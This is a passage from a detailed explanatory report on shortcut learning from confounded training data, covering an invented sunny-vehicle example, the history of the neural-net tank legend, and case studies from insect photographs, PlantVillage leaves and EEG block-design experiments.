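# Shortcut learning from confounded training data, and how data collection produces it

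## What is a shortcut, and how can a dataset contain one?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gives right answers on the data its developers collected by using a rule that stops working on other data. The rule often depends on how people made the examples. If photographers took most of their vehicle pictures in sunshine and most of their empty scenes under cloud, a model can score well at finding vehicles by telling bright pictures from dull ones, but it will then miss a vehicle in the rain. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered such cases from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software, and argued that they were symptoms of one problem that researchers had studied under many names.

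### Labels, training and the test score

Most classifiers are built by supervised training. Developers gather examples and label each with the answer they want, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle" for a photograph, or "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. A training algorithm then adjusts the numerical settings of a model, typically a neural network with millions of them, so that its outputs match the labels on as many of the examples as possible. Developers never specify what a vehicle looks like, so the algorithm has only the pictures and their labels to work from. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training produces.

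High accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that a model has learned the task, since a lookup table could achieve it too. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure accuracy on those. The standard method is to split one collected dataset at random into training and test examples. Both sets then come from the same process of finding, photographing and storing things (they are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.), so the test score is a sound estimate of accuracy on further examples from that process. Pictures from another season, camera or hospital come from a different process, and the score applies to them only to the extent that they resemble the collected ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count a mismatch between the test data and the population a claim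 is about as an error in its own right.

### A thousand photographs

In an invented example, simplified from an old story about a tank detector, a team wants a classifier that detects vehicles in outdoor scenes. It collects 1,000 photographs, 500 with a vehicle and 500 without. Most of the vehicle photographs (95%) were taken on sunny days, and most of the others (95%) on cloudy days.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Total |
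|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| No vehicle | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The weather is a *recording condition*, which is any circumstance of capture or processing that the label does not describe. Other examples are the camera, session, site and file compression. The vehicle is the *intended cue*, the part of the input that the label describes. In a photograph of a diseased leaf, the intended cue would be the lesion. The association between sun and vehicles is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the collected data but may not hold where the model will be used. A *confounded dataset* has such a correlation because of how people gathered the examples. Each combination of label and recording condition is a *cell*, and the two cells of 25 are *minority cells*. If the team had photographed every vehicle in sun and every empty scene under cloud,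 the minority cells would be empty and the dataset would be *fully confounded*, with nothing in it to show whether the label meant "vehicle" or "sunny".

Training might produce a brightness rule or a vehicle rule. The brightness rule answers "vehicle" for every sunny picture and "no vehicle" for every cloudy one. It is a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts the label through the spurious correlation instead of the intended cue. The vehicle rule looks for a vehicle. It is right 90% of the time in every cell, and errs on the rest because some vans are small or half hidden and some boulders look like vans.

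| Test photographs | Brightness rule | Vehicle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the collected 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Weather and vehicles unrelated | 50% | 90% |
| Association reversed (95% of vehicles in cloud, 95% of empty scenes in sun) | 5% | 90% |

The accuracies in the brightness column depend only on *q*, the share of photographs that show either sun with a vehicle or cloud without one, as most did in the collection. The brightness rule is right on exactly those photographs, so its accuracy is *q*. The vehicle rule's accuracy is always 0.90, so the brightness rule is more accurate when *q* is above 0.90 and less accurate when it is below. A random split has the same *q* as the collection, 0.95, so the brightness rule scores higher on it.

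Suppose the team sets aside 200 photographs at random. On average, these will include 95 sunny vehicles, 5 cloudy vehicles, 5 sunny empty scenes and 95 cloudy empty scenes. The brightness rule gets 190 right and the vehicle rule gets 180, so a team that chooses the model with the better test score will wrongly choose the one that relies on brightness. A larger test set would not help, because it would only measure the 95% and 90% accuracies more precisely. Both are already good estimates of accuracy on more pictures from the same photographers on the same sort of days.

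Ten of those 200 photographs, the ones from the minority cells, are the evidence against the brightness rule. It gets none of them right, while the vehicle rule gets about nine. But the team can see this only if somebody recorded the weather and broke the score down by it, and ten photographs give only a rough measurement. A fully confounded dataset would contain no such photographs.

Other ways of testing can change *q*. A *grouped split* keeps whole sessions, sites or devices out of training and tests on them. This exposes the brightness rule only if the held-out data break the pattern. If the team photographed vehicles on fine days at every site, holding out a site does not change *q*. An *external test* uses data that other people gathered separately, or that came from other places or equipment, so *q* is more likely to differ, but it may not. A more direct approach is to collect the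 data with a *crossed design*, in which the team records every label under every recording condition. With 250 photographs for each combination, for instance, the brightness rule would score 50% even on a random split.

### The same pattern in trained networks

Two small demonstrations show that training can produce a shortcut like the brightness rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once location no longer matched category, so it had learned location rather than shape. They point out that at least three rules solve the original task: shape, location, and a count of white pixels, because the moons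 are smaller. As long as all tests use i.i.d. data, nobody can tell which of the three a network has learned. This is strictly true for location because location predicts category in every picture in their toy dataset, which has no equivalent of the 25 cloudy vehicles.

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a counterpart to the reversed case. They took the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits, set the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9, and coloured each digit red or green. *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, reports that colour agreed with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule using shape alone would score 75%. Networks with ordinary training did well on the training sets but scored below chance on the test, because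 they classified mainly by colour. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset so that colour would predict the label better than shape during training, just as weather is the better predictor in the invented photographs, so the result is little evidence of how often real collections are like this.

### Overfitting, leakage and class imbalance

People often call this failure overfitting, a usage Bell and Wang record in the literature. The two look similar because both give good results in the laboratory and bad ones outside. In the stricter sense, overfitting means that a model has memorised individual training examples, or quirks of them, that do not recur. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the two by where the failure appears. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on a random test split, while a shortcut also passes that split and fails only on data that differ systematically.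 A network that had memorised 800 of the vehicle photographs might score 100% on those and 50% on the other 200. The team would notice that gap at once, but the brightness rule produces no gap, because it scores 95% on both sets.

A model can rely on a shortcut and also memorise training examples that contradict it. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary image network reached 100% training accuracy on every combination of bird type and background. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% on the worst combination. The network had most likely memorised many of the exceptions in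 training and relied on the background to classify new pictures.

Sagawa and colleagues then applied a much stronger penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions. Average test accuracy barely changed (95.7%), but accuracy in the worst cell fell to 21.3%. If overfitting were the only problem, accuracy in that cell should have risen.

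Label leakage, in the usual narrow sense, means that a model has information about the answer during training or testing that it will lack in use. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension from inputs that included whether the patient took hypertension drugs, and another that put images of the same patients in both the training and test sets. In the vehicle project, the equivalents would be a file name containing the word "vehicle", or two frames of the same van, taken seconds apart, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. Brightness is different because every future photograph will have a brightness, and only its relationship to the label changes.

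Whether the thousand photographs are a case of leakage depends on the definition. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition includes them, because it covers any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from collection, sampling or pre-processing. Their examples include a pneumonia model that failed on images from a different hospital. The narrow sense is more useful here because the repairs differ. Deleting a column or removing duplicates fixes leakage in the narrow sense, but neither would correct the imbalance created by the 475 photographs of vehicles in sunny weather.

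Class imbalance, finally, means that one label is much rarer than another. If 950 of the 1,000 photographs were empty, a rule that always answered "no vehicle" would also score 95%, for reasons that have nothing to do with weather. The actual collection has 500 photographs of each label. It also has 500 sunny and 500 cloudy ones, so a check of either total would find nothing wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the separation exact. They treat an image as made up of core features, which belong to the label, and attributes such as background or lighting, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label into three factors:

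P(label | image) = [P(core | label) / P(core)] × [P(attribute | label, core) / P(attribute | core)] × P(label)

Class imbalance distorts the last factor, and a spurious correlation distorts the middle one. For the photographs, the last factor is 0.5 for either label. If we leave out the core features for simplicity, the middle factor for "vehicle" given sunshine is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, because 95% of vehicle pictures are sunny, compared with 50% of all pictures. Sunshine alone therefore raises the probability of "vehicle" from 0.5 to 0.95. Cloud gives a factor of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, which lowers the probability to 0.05. Real datasets seldom have only one of these problems. Yang and colleagues find that Waterbirds has all three of a spurious correlation, an imbalance of labels and an imbalance of backgrounds.

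### Clever Hans and other names

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten showed his horse, Clever Hans, around Germany, claiming that Hans could do arithmetic and tap out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary cues in his questioner's posture and face. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

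In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name "Clever Hans" to classifiers. One of their classifiers recognised horses with excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and the classifier relied on it. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". They wrote that the model had "overfitted" the dataset, using quotation marks presumably because the test score had not revealed the problem.

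The more technical terms are less settled. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that there is still no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Bell and Wang reviewed what made a correlation "spurious" in 287 papers. In statistics the word means non-causal, but only 12 of the papers (4%) used a causal criterion. Far more common were the criteria that the correlation would not generalise to new data (44%) or was irrelevant to the task (36%). Others were that it was harmful (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%), and a paper could fall into several categories. The first two of these four criteria give the same result for the brightness rule, but they can give different results for the association between cows and grass, which holds across much of the world but has no bearing on what a cow is.

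Formal definitions also differ, and some give awkward results in certain cases. *UNMASK* (2026) counts an attribute as spurious if it shifts the probability of a label in the training data. Sunshine qualifies because it shifts the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, but visible wheels would qualify too, unless somebody has first decided which attributes to suspect. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires the spurious feature to add information about the target beyond what the core feature gives in training, and to add none in deployment. Taken literally, this excludes the case in which the core feature completely determines the label, because no other feature can then add information, although a model might still rely on the weather. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the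 label. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, as it is in any fully confounded dataset, and that its strength should not decide whether it is spurious.

From here on, this report follows Steinmann and colleagues in distinguishing a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which is a model's use of that correlation. A model may ignore a spurious correlation in its dataset, so finding one there does not show that the model has learned a shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it is not relevant to the task, whereas the definition above calls it spurious if it need not hold where the model will be used.

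The term "confounder" causes the most confusion. In causal analysis, it means a common cause of two things. In the vehicle project, that would be the shooting schedule, which fixed both the subject and the weather (causal diagrams later in the report show this). Many machine-learning papers use the word for the misleading feature itself. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls a watermark a confounder, and uses "group" for what this report calls a cell. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the causal meaning, and this report uses "confounded dataset" in that sense. The sunshine is the recording condition, and the schedule confounded the data.

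## Did a classifier ever learn the weather instead of the object?

Since at least the early 1990s, writers on machine learning have told a story about a neural network that learned the weather instead of tanks, but nobody has found evidence that it happened. The invented vehicle photographs are a simplified version of this story. In it, an army trains a network to find tanks, and the network passes its test but fails on new photographs because all the tank pictures came from sunny days and all the others from cloudy ones. The story may have started with a remark from the audience at a talk in the 1960s. Researchers have reported the same kind of mistake in other collections, including one of insects, and have found the conditions for it in a widely used collection of diseased leaves.

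### The tank story and its versions

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story from books, lectures, newspapers and web forums. The earliest in print is a 1992 article by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart. They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s. In their version, the army photographed a wood without tanks, and then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. A network learned to tell the two sets apart, even on pictures from each set that it had not seen in training. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on them. Someone then noticed that the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise a wood with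 shadows.

The story is technically plausible. Weather and the presence of tanks are fully confounded in its pictures, so a rule based on weather classifies every picture correctly, including the ones the researchers held back. If they then took all their new pictures on a single day, the rule would give the same answer for each and score 50% on an even mix of tanks and empty woods.

Later tellers changed almost everything except the moral.

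| Who told it | First set of pictures | Second set of pictures | How the mistake came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Tanks, sunny day | No tanks, cloudy day | New pictures from the same wood |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008 | Tanks, cloudy days | No tanks, sunny days | The Pentagon's own tests |
| Marvin Minsky, 2011 | Tanks, one roll of film | No tanks, another roll, developed differently | The researchers found out within hours |
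| Blay Whitby, 2012 | Tanks, morning | No tanks, afternoon | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |
| Tomaso Poggio, 2017 | American tanks, sunny day | Russian tanks, cloudy day | Analysts realised later |

In the version told by Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, researchers took 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and trained a network on half of each. The network classified all the remaining 100 correctly, but later did no better than chance at the Pentagon. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true. Minsky, one of the founders of the field, told his version as fact but named no institution, researcher or date.

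In the same talk, Minsky described another case much more specifically. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the two sets had different kinds of notes in one lower corner of the page, and the friend confirmed that the machine had used them. This is still only a recollection from many years later, but it is first-hand.

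Branwen's first reason for calling the tank story a legend is that its sources are missing. Authors who cite anything cite a recent retelling, often Dreyfus, which leads to no earlier source. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) noticed that the story came to read more like fact between two Dreyfus versions. The Dreyfus brothers' article introduces it as "the legend of" an early application, but Hubert Dreyfus left those words out when he repeated the story almost word for word in a book of the same year. Neither version has a citation. The book was a revision of one from 1972, which does not contain the story.

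Branwen's second reason is that the versions disagree. They place the event anywhere from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War, and the tanks may be American, Soviet or plywood. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. The versions also differ on the kind of error. In some, the network fails on pictures held back from the original collection, which would be overfitting, while in others it passes that test and fails only on a new collection. The third reason is that the story has the usual features of an urban legend: a neat moral, a respected institution in the background, and narrators who heard it from somebody else. Branwen also argues that present-day networks would be unlikely to make this exact mistake, but that has no bearing on whether an army's network once made it.

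Disagreement among retellings is weaker evidence than the missing source, because people also garble true stories. Branwen gives a recent example. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They had trained it badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its answers. By 2017 a writer was presenting it as an accidental failure.

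Kaufman added that the story lets people who hear it feel superior to the experts of the day, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. He also found it telling that nobody from such a project had ever come forward to set the record straight, but someone who claimed to have been in the audience at a presentation of one had come forward two years earlier.

### What the record from the 1960s contains

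In February 2013 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had run an image-processing company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. About 50 years earlier, he had attended a talk there that showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Afterward, he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them was from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

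Fredkin commented on both the data and the network. He could see from his seat that the two pictures differed in brightness, but his comment about the network was a guess, and his email mentions no test of it. Branwen infers from this that nobody ever confirmed the guess, since Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would probably have heard. The inference is reasonable, though it relies on a fifty-year-old memory of one question at one talk.

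Researchers were working on tank recognition at the time. Kanal and Randall built a two-level classifier at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania to find targets in aerial photographs, and described it in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964). Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had recognised tanks well enough for the army agency that paid for it to classify the final reports. The money for the next stage then went to a group working on a rival optical technique. According to Branwen, neither the paper nor the recollection mentions a failure like the one in the story.

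The Philco system also seems unlikely to have made this mistake. It reduced each photograph to black and white using a Laplacian, an operation that replaces the brightness of each point with its difference from the points around it. A simple version adds the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the middle value. If the middle point has brightness 100 and its neighbours have 100, 100, 100 and 60, the result is 360 − 400 = −40. If the sun comes out and adds 50 to every point, the result is 560 − 600, which is still −40. The engineers wrote in an earlier project report, which Branwen quotes, that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". A classifier working on such images could not have used overall differences in brightness between the original photographs.

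The network could still have used shadows, because a shadow has edges and the Laplacian preserves edges. The Laplacian therefore counts against Fredkin's explanation more than against the Dreyfus version, in which the network recognises a wood with shadows. Branwen adds that the Philco photographs appear to have been taken from low altitude in similar, perhaps controlled, lighting, which would have left little difference of either kind. Branwen also found the 1964 description of the Laplacian somewhat opaque.

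Branwen conjectures from this evidence that the legend began when Fredkin heard Kanal and Randall speak, some time between 1960 and 1963, and asked his question, which nobody could answer on the spot. In this reconstruction, listeners repeated the question, and the possible flaw became an actual one in the retelling. The army's secrecy would then have kept the researchers from publishing more results that could correct the rumour, until Dreyfus eventually put a finished version into print. No evidence places Fredkin at a talk by Kanal or Randall, and one detail fits poorly. Fredkin remembered a random net that somebody had trained, but Kanal stressed that his group had calculated its weights by statistical methods instead of training them step by step.

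Other groups were doing similar work. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported tests of the Mark I Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The machine's input was a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors that could not register shades of grey. An ordinary aerial photograph would have become a jumble of black spots, so Murray used solid silhouettes traced from photographs. The machine detected a ship against a cluttered background in 20 of 24 trials. The tanks in his experiments were storage tanks, which he represented as a regular grid of dots. This perceptron would probably have been unable to detect armoured vehicles half hidden behind trees, although Murray attributed its limitations to the sensors and not to perceptrons in general.

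*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005, is a closer match. It describes a learning program that adjusted its weights until it classified every training sample correctly, and its test images included tanks and various backgrounds. Branwen had argued that if the army had been paying for several such projects, declassified reports on them should have surfaced, and that tanks do not seem to have been a major interest of early neural-network researchers. This is one such report, so the Philco project is not the only possible source of the story, although the report is later than Branwen's date for Fredkin's talk.

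This evidence makes the usual version of the story very doubtful, but it doesn't rule out that some network of the period learned brightness. The army classified Kanal's final reports, and those of other projects may also have been classified, so a missing document is weaker evidence here than it would be in open research.

### Bubbles and boats

A better example comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, who made the mistake himself while working on recognising insects from photographs. In a statement that Branwen quotes, he explains that the project covered 54 classes of insects, kept in vials in boxes sorted by class. The student workers photographed one box at a time, and so one class at a time. The insects lay in alcohol, and the bubbles that formed in it differed from day to day.

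The classifier was surprisingly good. Dietterich's team then made a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of a photograph that most influence the classifier's answer. It showed that the classifier relied on the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich wrote that he was embarrassed to have made the oldest mistake in the book, "even if it was apocryphal".

Here the bubbles are the recording condition and the insect is the intended cue. If each box took a separate day, bubbles and class were fully confounded. If the students finished several boxes in a day, the bubbles would only have narrowed the answer to that day's classes. In either case, a random split would not have exposed the problem, as with the vehicles.

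The vehicle team could have thought to record the weather, but probably no one would have thought to record bubbles. Dietterich's lesson was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the vials in shuffled order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many classes. His account gives no accuracy figures, with or without the bubbles, so it does not show how much of the classifier's success depended on them. It is still much better evidence than the tank story that competent people make this mistake.

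Branwen's list of real cases also includes a 2017 competition to identify fish from photographs taken on fishing boats. One participant, Gidi Shperber, reported that a standard image network seemed to solve the task almost at once and then failed on the organisers' validation set. The boat in the picture had been enough to predict the kind of fish.

### Eight pixels from 54,305 leaves

The closest documented parallel to the weather story is PlantVillage, a collection of plant photographs published in 2015. It has 54,305 pictures of single leaves in 38 classes. Each class combines one of 14 crops with a condition, such as "tomato, late blight" or "apple, healthy". The photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with one digital camera, on sunny or cloudy days.

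Networks trained on PlantVillage usually score above 98% on a random split. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé reported 99% accuracy in 2016, but their network's accuracy fell to 31% on images from other online collections. They thought more, and more varied, images would solve the problem. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, suspected that the labels were tied to how the photos were taken, in which case more photos taken the same way would not help.

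To find out, he kept only eight of the 65,536 pixels in each image, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. Where the leaf doesn't reach those points, they show only the background and the light falling on it. He then trained a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees, with default settings on a random 80% of the images and tested it on the remaining 20%.

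The model classified 49.0% of the 10,861 test pictures correctly. Random guessing among the 38 classes would get 2.6% right.

Noyan ran the same procedure on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which sit in the middle of a uniform background, so the edges should contain no information about the digit. The model scored 11.7%, against 10% for random guessing among ten digits, which shows that the procedure doesn't produce high scores when there is nothing to learn from. But MNIST is an easy control, because its blank backgrounds don't vary with camera, surface or daylight. Leaves photographed in random order would have been a harder comparison, and would have shown how well eight pixels can predict the class when the photos aren't taken one class at a time.

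| What the model received | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage, eight edge pixels | 49.0% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, eight edge pixels | 11.7% | 10% |
| PlantVillage, blur of the whole picture | 11.7% | 2.6% |
| PlantVillage, blur of the leaf alone | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| PlantVillage, blur of the background alone | 10.8% | 2.6% |

The last three rows of the table show a test of a common remedy, cutting out the leaf and discarding the background. Noyan measured how blurred each picture was and trained the same kind of model on that single number. The model did about as well with the blur of the leaf alone as with the blur of the background or the whole picture. He concluded that removing the background does not remove the problem, because the camera and the light affect the leaf as well.

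The conclusion is plausible, but the blur figures support it only weakly. The 2.6% baseline assumes that all 38 classes are the same size. If one class held a tenth of the pictures, a model that always predicted that class would score 10%, roughly the accuracy achieved with blur, and Noyan does not report this comparison. The blur of a leaf may also depend partly on its veins and spots, which the classifier is meant to use. Neither objection weakens the eight-pixel result much. Always predicting the largest class could produce 49% only if that class held about half of the collection.

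The 49% accuracy doesn't establish whether the background reveals the disease or only the crop. It might reveal only the crop if the photographers finished one crop before starting the next. A model that always identified the crop correctly and guessed among its conditions would be right 14 times in 38, or 37%, if the classes were equal in size, and possibly much more often if they were not. The pixels also don't show that the weather was responsible. They depend on the colour of the background sheet and the state of the camera as well as the daylight, and Noyan had no list of which classes the photographers had shot in sun and which under cloud.

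The experiment proves that a model can get half the answers right on PlantVillage without any input from the diseased part of a leaf, but not that any particular network uses this shortcut. Suppose someone trained a model on eight pixels of sky from each of the 1,000 vehicle photographs. If those pixels always revealed the weather, the model would score about 95% on a random split. That score would not show whether the team's own network had learned the brightness rule or the vehicle rule, because the test does not involve that network. Noyan likewise did not examine a deep network. He predicted that models trained on PlantVillage will do much worse even on new pictures taken under similar conditions, but he did not test this.

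The fall from 99% to 31% happened in an actual network, but it has more than one possible explanation. The network may have relied on the light and the background sheet. It may also have learned what the lesions look like on single flat leaves and then failed on pictures with several leaves, other varieties or different stages of disease.

When Mohanty and colleagues trained a network on leaves with the background cut away, accuracy on PlantVillage fell by less than one percentage point. This shows that a network can classify the leaves without the background, but the network trained on the original images may still have used it. The network trained without backgrounds could also have identified the class from the lighting on the leaf instead of the disease.

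Adding pictures from elsewhere can also introduce a new shortcut. Noyan examined an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, on which Ferentinos had reported 99.53% accuracy in 2018. In 28 of those classes every picture came from the laboratory, in 18 every picture came from the field, and only 12 had both. Laboratory pictures are easy to tell from field pictures, and a network that learned to do so could rule out the 18 field-only classes for any laboratory picture and the 28 laboratory-only classes for any field picture, without using the lesions at all.

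## Which ways of collecting data tie recording conditions to labels?

Dietterich's students photographed one class of insect at a time, and the PlantVillage photographers may have done the same with their leaves. Giving each class its own session is one of five common ways in which a recording condition becomes associated with a label. People who build datasets can also take the classes from different sources, record an example differently depending on its suspected label, discard some examples afterward, or process the files of each class differently. Any of the five could produce the pattern in the vehicle photographs, but they need different fixes.

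*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls correlations of this kind "sampling-induced". It contrasts them with "world-induced" ones, such as the association between waterbirds and water, which would appear even in a random sample of birds.

In the diagrams below, an arrow from A to B means changing A can change B. Each diagram describes one entry in a dataset, so an arrow from "schedule" to "label" means the schedule influences whether the next photograph shows a vehicle.

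### Route 1: each class has its own session

label ← schedule → weather → brightness of the photograph

In the vehicle project, the shooting schedule is a confounder in the strict sense because it affected both whether a photo showed a vehicle and whether it was taken in sunshine, and neither of these caused the other.

A long dispute over brain recordings concerns the same way of collecting data. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp through electrodes. The signal partly reflects what the brain is doing, but it also drifts over time for unrelated reasons, such as changes in the skin. Two recordings made close together in time therefore tend to look alike, whatever the person is seeing.

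In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. They showed six people 50 pictures of each kind, for half a second each. They used a *block design*, in which each person saw all 50 pictures of one class in a row, then a blank screen for ten seconds, then the next class. If German shepherds came first and Egyptian cats second, one person's recordings from those two blocks would be:

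| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| German shepherd | 50 | 0 |
| Egyptian cat | 0 | 50 |

All the recordings for each class were made in a single 25-second block, so class and time were fully confounded. The researchers used 80% of the pictures for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Every test recording therefore came from the same block as about 40 training recordings with the same label. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The best earlier result the researchers cited was 29% accuracy, with 12 classes.

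### The case against the block design

Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, argued that the network had learned to recognise the block instead of the object. They first tested this on the original data by cutting each recording down to a single millisecond from a random moment. A network that recognised the brain's response to a picture should do worse when it can't see how that response unfolds. In their 2018 preprint, *Training on the test set?*, the original network still scored 92.9%, against 93.7% with the usual 440-millisecond window.

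Six new people then viewed the same 2,000 pictures, both in blocks by class and in random order. Five of the six saw the blocked version more than once. Every classifier tested fell to chance accuracy on the random-order recordings.

A failure in random order could also mean that people respond less clearly to pictures shown that way. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the time of recording alone could reveal the labels. The random-order recordings still came in groups of 50, with a pause after each group, and the researchers gave every recording in a group the same arbitrary label. The pictures in a group belonged to many classes, so they could not reveal the label. With the slow drift left in the signal, accuracy was nearly perfect. After the slowest frequencies were filtered out, a convolutional network still averaged 53.3%, almost the same as the 53.4% it had scored on the filtered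 block-design recordings with their true labels.

Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on one block-design run and tested them on another run from the same person. When both runs presented the classes in the same order, accuracy fell steeply but stayed above chance if the drift remained in the signal. When the second run used a different order, accuracy fell to chance. The classifiers had apparently learned how a recording changes with time since the start of the experiment.

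Their test across people is weaker evidence. Classifiers trained on five of the original participants performed at chance on the sixth. But Li and colleagues consider classification across people to be far beyond current methods, so accuracy could have been at chance even if the network had recognised objects within each person.

Part of the problem was that slow drift had not been filtered out. The original paper described a filter for this, but its authors told the critics by email that they had not applied it. When the critics applied such filters to the original data, the original network's accuracy dropped from about 93% to about 32%, still far above 2.5%. The critics attributed the remainder to the block design, which no filter can undo.

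### The reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues accepted that drift had inflated the 82.9% accuracy in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). On properly filtered data, the original network reached at best 21.8%, while their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8%. They argued that these lower figures reflected the brain's response to the pictures.

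The 48.8% came from activity at 55 to 95 cycles per second. Contrary to their view, a signal this fast can carry a slow drift, because its strength can change slowly. Tense facial muscles, for example, produce fast electrical activity that could last through a whole block.

Their blank-screen test is a better argument. A network that had learned the time of recording should assign the signal from a blank interval to the class shown just before or after it. Random guessing would do so 5% of the time, and their four networks did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time. This counts against simple drift as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a condition that lasts as long as the pictures are shown and stops when the screen goes blank.

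Palazzo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with arbitrary block labels, and their networks scored at most 11.4%. From this they concluded that drift inflated accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, where the critics had found about 50. But their own further results include larger figures. These experiments used the critics' frequency range, and EEG-ChannelNet reached 15.8% when they pooled everyone's recordings. The critics' convolutional network reached 19.6% when they trained it on each person separately, which by their count is 17.1 points above chance. (They count chance as 2.5%. Their 1,000 pictures in groups of 50 would make only 20 groups, and with one label for each, chance would be 5% and the margins 2.5 points smaller.)

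The first two rows below compare the same type of network, trained on each person separately.

| | Critics' recordings | Recordings in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Block design, true labels | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Random order, arbitrary block labels | 53.3% | 19.6% |
| Random order, true labels | At chance | At chance |
| Length of random-order session | Over 23 minutes | About 11.5 minutes |

Palazzo and colleagues blamed the length of the critics' sessions. The original experiment had four sessions, each with about four minutes of pictures, and rests between them. They argued that people who watch pictures for over 23 minutes without a break stop paying attention, which leaves little in the signal except drift. They also objected that showing pictures of different classes in quick succession makes the responses overlap. In their comparison, the inflation rises with duration, from 4.4 points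 at four minutes to 61.9 points at 28 minutes. However, the figure for the shortest duration comes from the blank-screen test and those for the two longest come from another laboratory, so the sessions differ in more than duration. Shorter sessions would also leave the confounding in place, because each class would still occupy one stretch of 25 seconds.

### Later recordings in random order

Four of the critics then tested how much of the signal remains when recording time gives no clue to the class. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021), recorded one man's responses to 40,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, in ten sessions over half a year. Each picture appeared for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, which partly addresses the objection about overlapping responses. Every run of 400 pictures contained ten from each class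 in random order.

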